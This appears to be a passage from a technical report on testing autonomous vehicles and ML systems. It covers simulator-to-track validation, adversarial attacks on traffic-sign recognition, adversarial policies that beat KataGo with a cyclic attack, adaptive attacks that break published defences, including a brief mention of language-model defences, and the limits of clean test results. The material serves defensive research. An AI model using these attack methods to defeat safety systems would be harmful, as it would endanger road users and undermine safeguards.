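Even if the scenario could occur, the simulator may get the outcome wrong. The most direct check is to repeat the test with a real vehicle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did so with a self-driving Lincoln and a pedestrian dummy on a Californian test track they had copied in detail in a simulator. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a one-sixteenth-scale car, and Liu and colleagues took two of their scenarios to a closed road. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, required three simulators to agree instead of using a physical car.

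| Study | Where the second test took place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Full-size car on a track | Unsafe in 5 of 8 runs of simulated failures and 1 of 15 runs of simulated passes |
| Stocco and colleagues | Small car on an indoor track | Same severity score in 185 of 321 configurations |
| Liu and colleagues | Unnamed vehicle on a closed road | Failure in 11 of 15 runs (73.3%) and 9 of 15 runs (60%) |
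| Sorokin and colleagues | A third simulator | 70% of the failures checked happened again, on average |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't rank the simulators.

Fremont and colleagues used the most informative design, because they also repeated tests that the car had passed. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They simulated 1,294 versions with different timings. About 2% broke the safety rule, which required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. They then repeated seven versions on the track, including two that had failed in simulation and five that had passed, three of them close to failures.

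The car hit the dummy in one run of a failing version. If the simulator had no predictive value and the runs were independent, a split as uneven as 5 of 8 against 1 of 15 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The simulator therefore had some predictive value. How often its failures carry over is much less certain, because with eight runs the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91%.

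The result also covers only one scenario and one car. The researchers chose tests partly for whether the track equipment could reproduce them, and left out a group of simulated failures that the equipment couldn't easily handle. The safety rule is stricter at the car's sides than at the front. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre but the side is only 0.95 metres away, so a pedestrian can break the rule while standing more than a metre from the door.

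A single repeat on the track can easily mislead. In four runs of one failing version, the closest distances were 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 metres, so the same test produced two unsafe runs and two safe ones. If a real failure shows up in five runs out of eight, a tester who tries it once has a 3/8 chance of missing it. After three tries the chance of missing it every time is

(3/8)³ ≈ 5%

again assuming independent runs. Some of the variation came from the equipment, since somebody had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. But identical simulations also gave different results, which points to the car's software or its connection to the simulator.

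Liu and colleagues road-tested two scenarios. When a pedestrian emerged from a hidden spot, the car failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs. When a scooter accelerated towards the car as it turned left, the car failed to change course in 9 of 15. Calling these tests "definitive, physical-world evidence" that the scenarios reveal real risks, as the researchers do, is too strong, because they report no runs in which they expected the car to cope. A reader therefore can't tell whether these scenarios are especially difficult or the car was generally bad at avoiding obstacles.

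The vehicle also wasn't one of the systems that had failed in simulation, so the tests don't show that any particular simulated failure also occurs in a real car. A real car can fail in scenes like the generated ones, though, and this one did even though the researchers had limited its speed for safety. But both scenarios were hand-picked from a much larger set, and an experienced driving instructor could have suggested either.

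### Failures that the simulator misses

The "nearly 60%" that Stocco and colleagues report is the share of tests in which the simulated and physical laps had the same score, including those in which neither car failed. It isn't the share of simulated failures that happened again on the physical car. They trained three lane-keeping models for the simulator and the same three designs again for the small car. Each test disturbed the camera images in one way, such as adding blur or artificial fog, and let the car drive one lap. A lap scored 0 if nothing went wrong and up to 15 if the car left the track early and couldn't recover. The scores matched in 58% of the tests with ordinary disturbances and 56% of those with attacks.

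With ordinary disturbances, the physical car did worse than the simulated one in 76 of 285 configurations and better in 44. The physical car went off the road in 25 of the 86 configurations that the simulated car completed cleanly. A tester who checked only for false alarms from the simulator would have missed those 25 failures.

Stocco and colleagues found a way to catch most of them with fewer physical tests. They estimated each network's uncertainty by disabling random parts of it during the simulated lap and measuring how much its steering varied. Repeating only the 42 clean laps with above-median uncertainty would have exposed 21 of the 25 failures and saved about half of the physical tests. Nobody knows yet whether this works for a full-size car in traffic.

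For two of the three models, deliberate attacks caused fewer failures on the small physical car than in simulation. The number of configurations that failed, out of 12, fell from 8 to 0 for one model and from 12 to 10 for another, and stayed at 12 for the third. The researchers suggest that noise in real images interferes with the calculated pattern, and they conclude that testing such attacks in simulation alone is enough.

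Thirty-six configurations are too few to support this conclusion. The researchers added the attack to the camera's images digitally, so printing and changes in viewing angle could not weaken it. The simulator and the car also used separately trained networks, which may account for part of the difference. Exaggerating an attack's effect is the safer error, but a simulator can't test attacks it can't reproduce, such as a laser shone into a real lens.

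### When simulators disagree

Track tests take a lot of work. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their scenario, and another half-day for around 25 runs. Rerunning a failed test in a second simulator takes much less work, but it often gives a different result. Sorokin and colleagues show a 70-metre road with three bends where the same lane-keeping model stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others.

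One method searches for roads that make the car fail in two simulators at once. A sample of these failures is then repeated five times in a third simulator, and a failure passes only if the car fails every time. On average, 70% passed, compared with 47% and 65% for two rival methods, one of which searched with a single simulator. Some of that advantage is built into the comparison, because a failure that has already happened in two simulators is more likely to happen in a third than one that has happened in only one.

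The results also depended heavily on which two simulators the search used. For one driving model, 99% of failures held up with one pair and 55% with another. For a different model, only 25% held up with the first pair. A company that picks two simulators for convenience can't assume that its own percentage will match the average.

Simulators can agree and still be wrong, because they may leave out the same things. All three simulated a dry road in sunny weather, so a failure that occurs only on a wet road couldn't appear in any of them. Two of them also use the same game engine and similar physics.

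Requiring simulators to agree on a failure can also throw out real failures. If one simulator models tyre grip accurately and two model it crudely, a car that skids on a real bend may skid only in the accurate one, and a majority vote would then dismiss the skid. It therefore seems sensible to use agreement to decide which failures to test on the track first, without treating the rest as false alarms.

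### Cars that remember signs

A model can be wrong in reality as well as in simulation and still cause no trouble, because the rest of the car may not act on the error. For traffic signs, the best evidence of this comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested commercial cars with attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limits. In 28 of 30 combinations of attack and car, the attack had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacker hadn't studied.

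Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the drop, because the researchers first reproduced three attacks in the original conditions and got success rates close to or above the published ones. The four car models came from some of the best-selling brands in America, and the researchers estimate that their results could apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. But the two exceptions matter, because a published attack could work every time against certain functions of certain cars.

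Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason for the low rate. Once these cars detect a sign, they store its type and position until they pass it, whereas ordinary object tracking usually discards a detection within three seconds. To hide a sign from these cars, an attack has to succeed at every moment when they could detect the sign.

If there are n such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, then

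probability of hiding the sign = pⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the probability is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. An attack that works 90% of the time on single images therefore hides the sign in all 20 images on only about 12% of approaches.

Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, because the attacker needs to succeed only once:

probability of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fake sign that fools the car at only 5% of moments has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64 chance of fooling it at least once in 20 moments. The tests on commercial cars covered only attempts to hide signs, so the 28 failures offer little reassurance about fake ones.

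Wang and colleagues re-examined earlier attacks on sign recognition using measures that account for a car's memory of signs it has already detected. Some attacks had reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90%, but by these measures their rates fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the model. The drive-by test with stickers on a stop sign also looks weaker when memory is considered. The attack failed in about 15% of the sampled frames, and a correct detection in just one of those frames could have been enough for a car with such memory.

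### When the moments aren't independent

The 12% figure assumes independence, but successive camera images are far from independent because they show the same sign in nearly the same light and from almost the same angle. Suppose the stickers work at all 20 moments on cloudy days and at none on sunny days, and nine days in ten are cloudy. The success rate for single images is still 90%, but the attack hides the sign on 90% of approaches instead of 12%.

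The stickers can also succeed at 90% of moments even though the car detects the sign on every approach. This happens if they always work at the first 18 of 20 moments, when the sign is far away, but never at the last two, when it is large in the picture.

The same average over separate frames is therefore consistent with any overall success rate from 0 to 90%. Testers need to record whole approaches, in different light and at different speeds, and count in how many the car never detects the sign.

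An attack that hides a sign from the car may not cause a crash, because a human driver may see the sign or the car may have a map that shows it.

A system can also fail when its detector is working. Fremont and colleagues blamed only one of the six unsafe track runs in their study on a failure to detect the pedestrian. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it seems to have switched back and forth between giving way and going first.

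Small errors can also build up, since each steering command changes the next camera image. Stocco and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall spread of steering angles between the simulated and physical cars, but the cars took noticeably different paths around the track. Comparing only the steering commands would have made the simulator seem more faithful than it was.

### Whether real attackers would bother

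If a failure can happen in ordinary traffic, such as when a pedestrian walks out from behind a lorry, engineers have a reason to fix it whatever attackers do. The attacker's motives matter for failures that would almost never arise by chance, such as a misreading caused by a carefully calculated pattern of stickers.

"Real attackers don't compute gradients" is a slogan in machine-learning security. It means that criminals and vandals use the easiest method that works, which is rarely the mathematics in research papers. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. They deliberately exploited how the cars behaved, using a repeatable method that took no knowledge of machine learning.

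The commercial sign tests partly support the slogan. The researchers calculated patterns on publicly available models, then tried them on cars whose software they couldn't inspect. An outsider with a printer would be in much the same position, and most of the patterns wouldn't have worked.

But an attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient if somebody else has published the result. If each attempt had the same 2-in-30 chance of working, independently of the others, ten attempts would give her about an even chance of finding one that works:

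1 − (28/30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

In practice, the successes may all come from one or two car models. An owner of one of these models might succeed almost at once, and her pattern would probably work on other cars with the same software. Owners of other models might never succeed, however many times they tried.

A lack of recorded attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a fleet drives for n car-years without a recorded attack. By the 3/n rule from the first section, this shows with 95% confidence that recorded attacks happen less than about 3/n times per car-year. If investigators recognise only a share d of the attacks that occur, the limit on all attacks is

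3 / (d × n)

Over 100 million car-years, that is three attacks if detection is perfect, or 150 if investigators recognise one attack in fifty. The one-in-fifty figure is invented, but a low share is plausible because a crash caused by stickers on a sign could look like driver error, especially if rain or the attacker removes the stickers before anyone examines the junction.

The record of past attacks also depends on what attackers could achieve at the time. An attack on sign recognition achieves little when a driver is watching the road and the car only displays the speed limit on the dashboard. The same attack is more useful against a car that obeys the sign with nobody at the wheel, so a lack of recorded attacks on the first kind of car is weak evidence about whether the second will be attacked.

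An unlikely attack can justify precautions if it could cause grave harm. If an attack that would kill a hundred people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll is one death every ten years. A carmaker that can remove that risk with an inexpensive check against a map has reason to do so before any attack occurs.

However, this argument can justify taking almost any weakness seriously, because people can imagine a catastrophic attack on almost anything. A useful test is how much the weakness would add to what an attacker can already do. Stickers on one stop sign add little for someone who could unscrew the sign, while a method that works on thousands of cars at once, from a distance or without leaving evidence, adds a great deal.

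Carmakers could collect better evidence about real attacks. After a crash in which a car misread a sign or missed an object, they could keep the camera images from the whole approach and photograph the junction before anyone cleans it.

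## Whether repairing a found failure removes the weakness

After confirming that a failure is real, engineers usually repair the system and rerun the failed test. If the system passes, they know only that it handles that test. The underlying weakness may remain and cause another failure in a slightly different situation.

### Three levels of repair

A repair can fix a single case, a class of similar cases, or the cause. SMIRK, for example, kept missing one construction worker because its second network rejected him as unfamiliar. Adding pictures of this worker to the training data of both networks would probably fix that case. To fix the class, the developers would have to make SMIRK brake for people in any kind of work clothes, including clothes that aren't in the training pictures. The cause is that SMIRK ignores a pedestrian whenever the image looks too unfamiliar. The developers could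 fix that by making the car slow down for unfamiliar objects, but it would then also slow down for harmless ones.

Each level needs its own test. Rerunning the failed test checks the case. To check the class, testers need new examples that the engineers didn't use for the repair, such as a road worker in a different uniform. To check the cause, testers need to search again for any way to bring about the same harm.

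### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a repair in which developers add the failures they have found to the training data, with the correct answers, and train the model on them. In the most thorough version, they attack the model throughout training:

1. A program takes a batch of training images and looks for the allowed change to each one that most increases the current model's loss.
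2. The model trains on the changed images with their original labels.
3. The program attacks the updated model, which may have different weaknesses, and the cycle repeats.

This amounts to minimising the worst-case loss described in the section on treating a model as an opponent. The model trains only on the allowed changes that the attacking program finds. Whether it also learns to handle other changes has to be tested, and researchers have done so in unusual detail in the board game Go.

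### How a weak player beats KataGo

Go suits this research because its rules are clear, losing a game harms nobody, and the best programs play far better than any person. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these experiments began, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

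Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The copy did not learn from its defeats, so any trick that worked once would keep working. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to its parameters. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program and learned little, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved it on to stronger versions and then allowed KataGo more search.

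The first weakness the adversary found involved passing. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass before removing them. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo then received no points for that territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search, and learning the trick took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

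The researchers then wrote a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But when they trained a new adversary against the patched version, it found a different weakness, which they call the cyclic attack. It works like this:

1. The adversary places a group of stones where KataGo can surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones.
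3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually occupies the empty points next to it.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere, because its network rates the ring as safe.
5. The adversary takes the last empty point and captures the whole ring at once.

For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A human player would see the danger and capture the stones inside the ring first.

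The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary otherwise plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

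### Three repairs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already begun one of them, training on attack positions. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games began from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary. KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 94% of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

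But the adversary recovered after more training against the new network and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Later networks, with more practice on attack positions, lost even more often to newly trained adversaries. One of these used a completely different attack, which got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. In February 2024, the developer added examples of the latest attacks to the training data. By May, another adversary was winning with a cyclic attack that used a larger ring.

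For the second repair, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker, trained against it, won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536 visits.

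The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had not been trained against the defenders from the earlier rounds. It started from a very early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The new attacker still learned a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, but that was still 1,401 days on one graphics processor of the type they used, or two weeks on a hundred.

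The nine rounds also made the program worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the starting version of KataGo beat the repaired one in 66% of games.

The third repair was a different network architecture. The Go programs known to have the weakness apparently all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 search visits. With twice as many, it still lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it.

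The table compares the attackers. The last column shows the computing used to train each attacker, including any earlier version it started from, divided by the computing used for the defender.

| Repair | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 (two-stone trick) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
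| Attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New architecture | 65,536 | 78% | not comparable |

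The share for the new architecture would be misleading because the researchers trained that defender only briefly.

### What the repairs gained

The repairs gave partial protection. Both kinds of adversarial training made KataGo nearly immune to the attacks it had practised against, and new attacks became harder to find. The separate attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help it. The original cyclic attack had carried over to larger searches much more easily.

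However, a low win rate can also mean that the attacker is weak. In the nine-round experiment, three of the intermediate defenders seemed hard to beat, but the last attacker beat them too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Similarly, a different attacker played each version of KataGo, so the table doesn't show that KataGo became more vulnerable between December 2023 and May 2024.

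A KataGo developer suggested why the weakness was so persistent in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the experiments. Rings are rare when KataGo plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them, and they come in an enormous number of kinds. The developer lists about ten features that matter, such as the size of the ring, whether it encloses safe space of its own, and whether there is another ring inside it. If each feature had only two possible values, there would already be

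2¹⁰ = 1,024

kinds of ring. An adversary that finds one kind that works has little reason to look for others. Nine rounds of training therefore cover only a small part of the class, unless the defender learns something that applies to all rings. Human players do learn something general, and according to Tseng and colleagues they find all the variants about equally easy to defend against.

Training fixed many individual cases but not the whole class of failures. The researchers changed the architecture to fix the cause, but this failed because they had identified the wrong cause, or at least not the only one. They now suspect self-play training, in which a program never faces an opponent that plays differently.

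Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might still work. But in their nine rounds, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well the current one would do.

The rule about passing held up better than any of the trained repairs. The researchers could describe the whole class of mistakes exactly and forbid it, which nobody has managed to do for rings. But the rule gave no protection against the next weakness.

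### Testing a repair with an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. The original Go adversary was no longer adaptive after KataGo's retraining. It won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when KataGo's search was limited to 32 visits. That result alone would have suggested that the weakness was fixed, but a retrained adversary could win nearly half its games against the same network when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

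Researchers trying to protect image classifiers have repeatedly made attacks harder to find without removing the underlying weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked mainly by disrupting the gradient, which attackers follow to find image changes that fool the classifier, but such changes still existed.

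Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before the classifier receives the image. Raising a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But raising it to 0.58 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so an attacker can still fool the classifier if she knows which way to change the pixels. She can find this out by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, then checking the result on the complete defended model.

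With this and similar methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Used alone, each of those six left accuracy under attack at 9% or less. Adversarial training did better. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained this way still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly under attack, and the new attacks didn't disprove the group's claims about it. The protection was only partial, and training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others.

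By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence tested it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 such defences and got past all of them. Their attacks used existing techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences had survived. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had searched for the wrong thing, so even a perfect search could have missed harmful images.

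Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often made a model less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training rarely finds the harmful images, the model trains on few of them. No single attack worked against all 13 defences, so they concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks for each defence and can't fully automate this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also got past 12 recent language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

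A carmaker that has repaired a pedestrian detector should give it to testers who took no part in the repair and tell them exactly what changed. These testers need at least as much time and computing power as those who found the original failure, because even a partly effective repair makes the next failure harder to find. Rerunning the old attacks is still useful because it shows whether a later update has undone the repair.

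### How far the Go results apply to cars and hospitals

A Go program has to keep playing whatever its opponent does, but the operators of a car or medical device can avoid some situations altogether. A robotaxi company can keep its cars away from a difficult junction or off the road in snow. A hospital can send scans from an unfamiliar machine to a radiologist instead of the model. Like the rule about passing, these restrictions exclude a whole class of situations without relying on the model to learn anything. They work only if the system can tell when it has left its permitted conditions, and that may depend on a learned detector.

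Designers can also add an independent safeguard. Suppose that an attack still fools a repaired sign detector on 42% of approaches, and that a separate check against a map misses 5% of those errors. The car then misreads the sign on

0.42 × 0.05 = 2.1%

of approaches. Nobody has to find and repair every weakness in the detector to get this improvement. The calculation assumes that the map check fails independently, though, and an adaptive attacker would look for signs that are missing from the map, such as temporary ones at roadworks. A safeguard can also cause failures of its own, as SMIRK's second network did.

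A repair can work very well against accidents and still be nearly useless against a determined attacker, because weather and ordinary traffic don't adapt to it. If a weakness has 1,000 equally common variants and a repair fixes 950 of them, accidents from that weakness fall by 95%. But an attacker who can search for the remaining 50 may succeed as often as before once she has found one. Engineers should therefore decide whether they are trying to prevent accidents or attacks before they judge a repair.

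In other ways, a Go program should be easier to defend than a self-driving car. The program is already far better than any human at the task, and its opponent can only make legal moves. Tseng and colleagues argue that if adversarial training fails there, it will probably struggle more in open-ended settings. That seems right for retraining alone, but the argument is weaker for a complete car that has speed limits and several sensors and is allowed to stop.

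### Recent results from driving simulators

Adversarial training has produced more encouraging results for simulated cars. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a program that alternately trains a driver and the traffic around it. The traffic learns to make the driver do badly, but the program penalizes it for straying too far from how people normally drive.

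The researchers compared drivers trained this way with drivers trained only on recorded traffic. They also tested both groups against attack methods that had played no part in the training. These are the average crash rates across six learning algorithms:

| Test traffic | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained adversarially |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| The program's own attacks | 37.4% | 28.9% |
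| CAT, another attack method | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| SAGE, another attack method | 33.9% | 26.3% |
| Simple heuristic attacks | 31.0% | 21.7% |

The improvement carried over to all three unfamiliar kinds of attack, which suggests that the drivers learned more than how to handle particular cases. They also got better in recorded traffic, whereas the Go program that went through nine rounds got worse at ordinary play. In especially dangerous scenes taken from real driving records and replayed in the simulator, near misses fell from about 90% to 63%. After the same kind of training, the crash rates of two existing route-planning models fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and from 39.6% to 30.5%.

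But these drivers still crashed in about one in six replays of recorded traffic, which would be unacceptable on a real road. A poor driver has many common mistakes to correct, so the results provide little evidence about whether the same training would remove a good driver's rare mistakes.

The choice of attacks also matters. Training worked less well when the program always picked the most damaging attack, probably because a driver that crashes whatever it does learns very little. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) instead chooses scenes according to the current driver's predicted chance of success. It reports a crash rate 26% lower than with its standard form of adversarial training, and its drivers needed 59% as many training steps to reach a set level of performance.

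*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) uses a good method to check whether a repair works beyond its training cases. The researchers trained a driving program on failures from one set of scenes, then tested it on a separate set, at the original attack strength and with the strength setting doubled. They also found that two driving programs with the same 51% failure rate had different kinds of collision, so failures collected from one program may be poor training material for another.

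A stricter test would follow the method Tseng and colleagues used in Go. It would freeze the repaired driver, train a new attacker against it with a large computing budget, and then repeat on a test track the crashes the attacker finds.

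## What can be concluded when testing finds nothing

When a repaired system withstands every attack testers can mount, the strength of that evidence for safety depends on whether the same attacks would have exposed a dangerous system. A manufacturer will want to conclude that the system is safe because the attacks found nothing.

### From a clean test to a claim of safety

That sentence leaves out most of the argument. In full, the manufacturer is assuming that:

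1. The testers attacked the same system that people will use.
2. Any dangerous cases were among those the testers could have tried.
3. The testers would probably have found a dangerous case if there was one.
4. They would have recognised it as a failure and reported it.
5. Neither the system nor its surroundings will change in a way that matters.
6. A system without such failures is safe enough.

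The tested system often differs from the one in use, as happened when a supplier kept retraining a carmaker's pedestrian detector. A robotaxi service also includes remote staff who assist the cars, and a test of the driving software doesn't cover them.

Testers can try only the cases their simulator or test track can produce, and even among those, a search may stop too early to find a failure, as some did in the Go experiments.

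Testers also need a rule for what counts as a failure. If they count only collisions, a car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off will pass the test if it hits nobody.

A clean result can also go out of date when the developers retrain the model or someone publishes a new attack. Resistance to attack is only part of safety. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, sometimes hit a pedestrian even though its detector had worked perfectly.

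If each of the six assumptions independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If one was false, the system might still be safe, but the clean test would no longer be a good reason to think so.

### Why the 3/n rule does not fit chosen tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent and drawn at random from normal use. Adversarial testing violates both assumptions, because testers choose the cases and use each result to decide what to try next.

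Suppose a program makes 10,000 attempts to hide a pedestrian by altering the camera image, and every attempt fails. If each attempt used a new, randomly chosen image, the rule of three would limit the program's success rate to about 3 in 10,000. That limit doesn't apply to how often the car misses pedestrians on the road, or to how often a better program would succeed. Testers can use importance sampling to estimate a failure rate from tests they chose deliberately, but only if they know how common each case is and sample every kind of case that can fail.

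A car that survives the hardest test cases may still fail in situations that look easier, because what makes driving hard differs from one situation to another. For example, 10,000 hostile cut-ins at high speed don't test what a car does when it is stopped beside a school bus.

### How much a clean test should change your mind

Bayes' rule gives a better way to interpret a clean test. It starts with the probability that the system has a particular flaw before the test, called the prior, and updates it with the result. Let s be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it finds the flaw if the flaw is present. If the test never reports a flaw that isn't there, then

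P(flaw | clean test) = P(flaw) × (1 − s) / [ P(flaw) × (1 − s) + 1 − P(flaw) ]

If 300 of 1,000 braking systems have a certain flaw, the prior probability that any one of them has it is 30%. A test with a sensitivity of 0.8 detects the flaw in 240 of the 300 and misses it in 60. The 700 systems without the flaw also pass, so 60 of the 760 that pass have the flaw, or about 8%. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the test misses the flaw in 210 systems, so 210 of the 910 that pass have it, or about 23%.

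The table gives the probability of a flaw after a clean test:

| Prior | Sensitivity 0.3 | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 23% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 51% | 23% | 7% |

A good test that finds nothing in a doubtful system can therefore leave the same 23% chance of a flaw as a weak test of a more promising system. Lowering the chance of a flaw from 30% to below 1% with a single test would require a sensitivity of about 98%.

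Several weak tests can add up to a strong one. Five independent tests with a sensitivity of 0.3 would together miss a flaw 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time, slightly less often than one test with a sensitivity of 0.8. But if the same team runs the same test program five times, it will probably keep missing any flaw it missed the first time.

The calculation only makes sense for a specific flaw. A network with millions of parameters almost certainly gets some input wrong, so the prior for "any flaw at all" is close to 100%, and no clean test result will lower it much. It is more useful to ask whether someone could place an object in the lane that makes the car brake on more than one pass in ten.

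The prior is also partly a judgement. A company might base it on how many of its last 20 releases turned out to have a serious flaw of that kind, but a release with a redesigned detector may not resemble the others. Engineers who disagree about the prior can each use their own and check whether they still disagree after the test.

### Why testers seldom know the sensitivity

Testers can calculate sensitivity for planted flaws, such as those in TrojAI and the audits for hidden objectives, but not for flaws that arose naturally.

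Even planted flaws usually give only a rough estimate of a team's sensitivity. If the team finds eight of ten, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If the prior probability of a flaw was 30%, the probability after a clean test could then be from about 1% to 19%, and that range assumes natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

Two teams working separately can estimate each other's sensitivity. If one team finds 10 flaws and the other finds 6 of the same flaws, this suggests that the other team's sensitivity is about 60%. That estimate is probably too high, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. The method also gives no estimate if neither team finds anything.

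After release, a company can also estimate what share of serious flaws its tests caught. If the tests caught 40 before release and another 10 were discovered on the road, the tests caught at most 80%, and less if some flaws are still hidden. This estimate requires someone to trace each failure on the road to its cause and determine which test should have caught it. Many organisations instead report things that are easier to count.

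### Counting what the tests exercised

Software engineers have long measured what share of a program's lines their tests run. A line that never runs can't reveal its bugs, so low coverage is a clear warning. Lines of code tell testers little about a neural network, though, because nearly every input runs the same code with different numbers. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*, which also introduced the test generator of that name:

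neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold.

The backdoored toy model from the section on data and training shows a weakness of this measure. It had one feature for a person-like shape and one for a yellow square, and it missed pedestrians only when both were present. Suppose one test image shows a pedestrian without a square and another shows a square on an empty road. Together they activate both features, so coverage is 100%. The model classifies both images correctly, so the tests don't reveal the backdoor.

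In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They modified existing attack programs so that the altered images would activate more neurons. Higher coverage went with fewer failures found, less natural images and wrong answers concentrated in fewer classes. This doesn't prove that coverage is useless for every network, but a supplier who raises it from 60% to 90% hasn't necessarily improved the tests.

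Later work mostly supports the criticism. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated another critical study with a larger network and higher-resolution images, and confirmed that coverage-guided tests found failures less effectively than gradient-based attacks. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) measured how varied the test images were instead of which neurons they activated. One of its diversity measures was a much better guide than neuron coverage to how many faults a test set would reveal, although a varied set can still leave out conditions such as snow.

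Scenario coverage is easier to interpret because it counts situations such as "child, from the left, at dusk", but the result still depends on how engineers define those situations. SMIRK's 25 simulated encounters covered about 1% of the possible combinations of settings but 100% of the pairs of values. Rain wasn't one of the settings, so neither figure reflects whether the system was tested in it.

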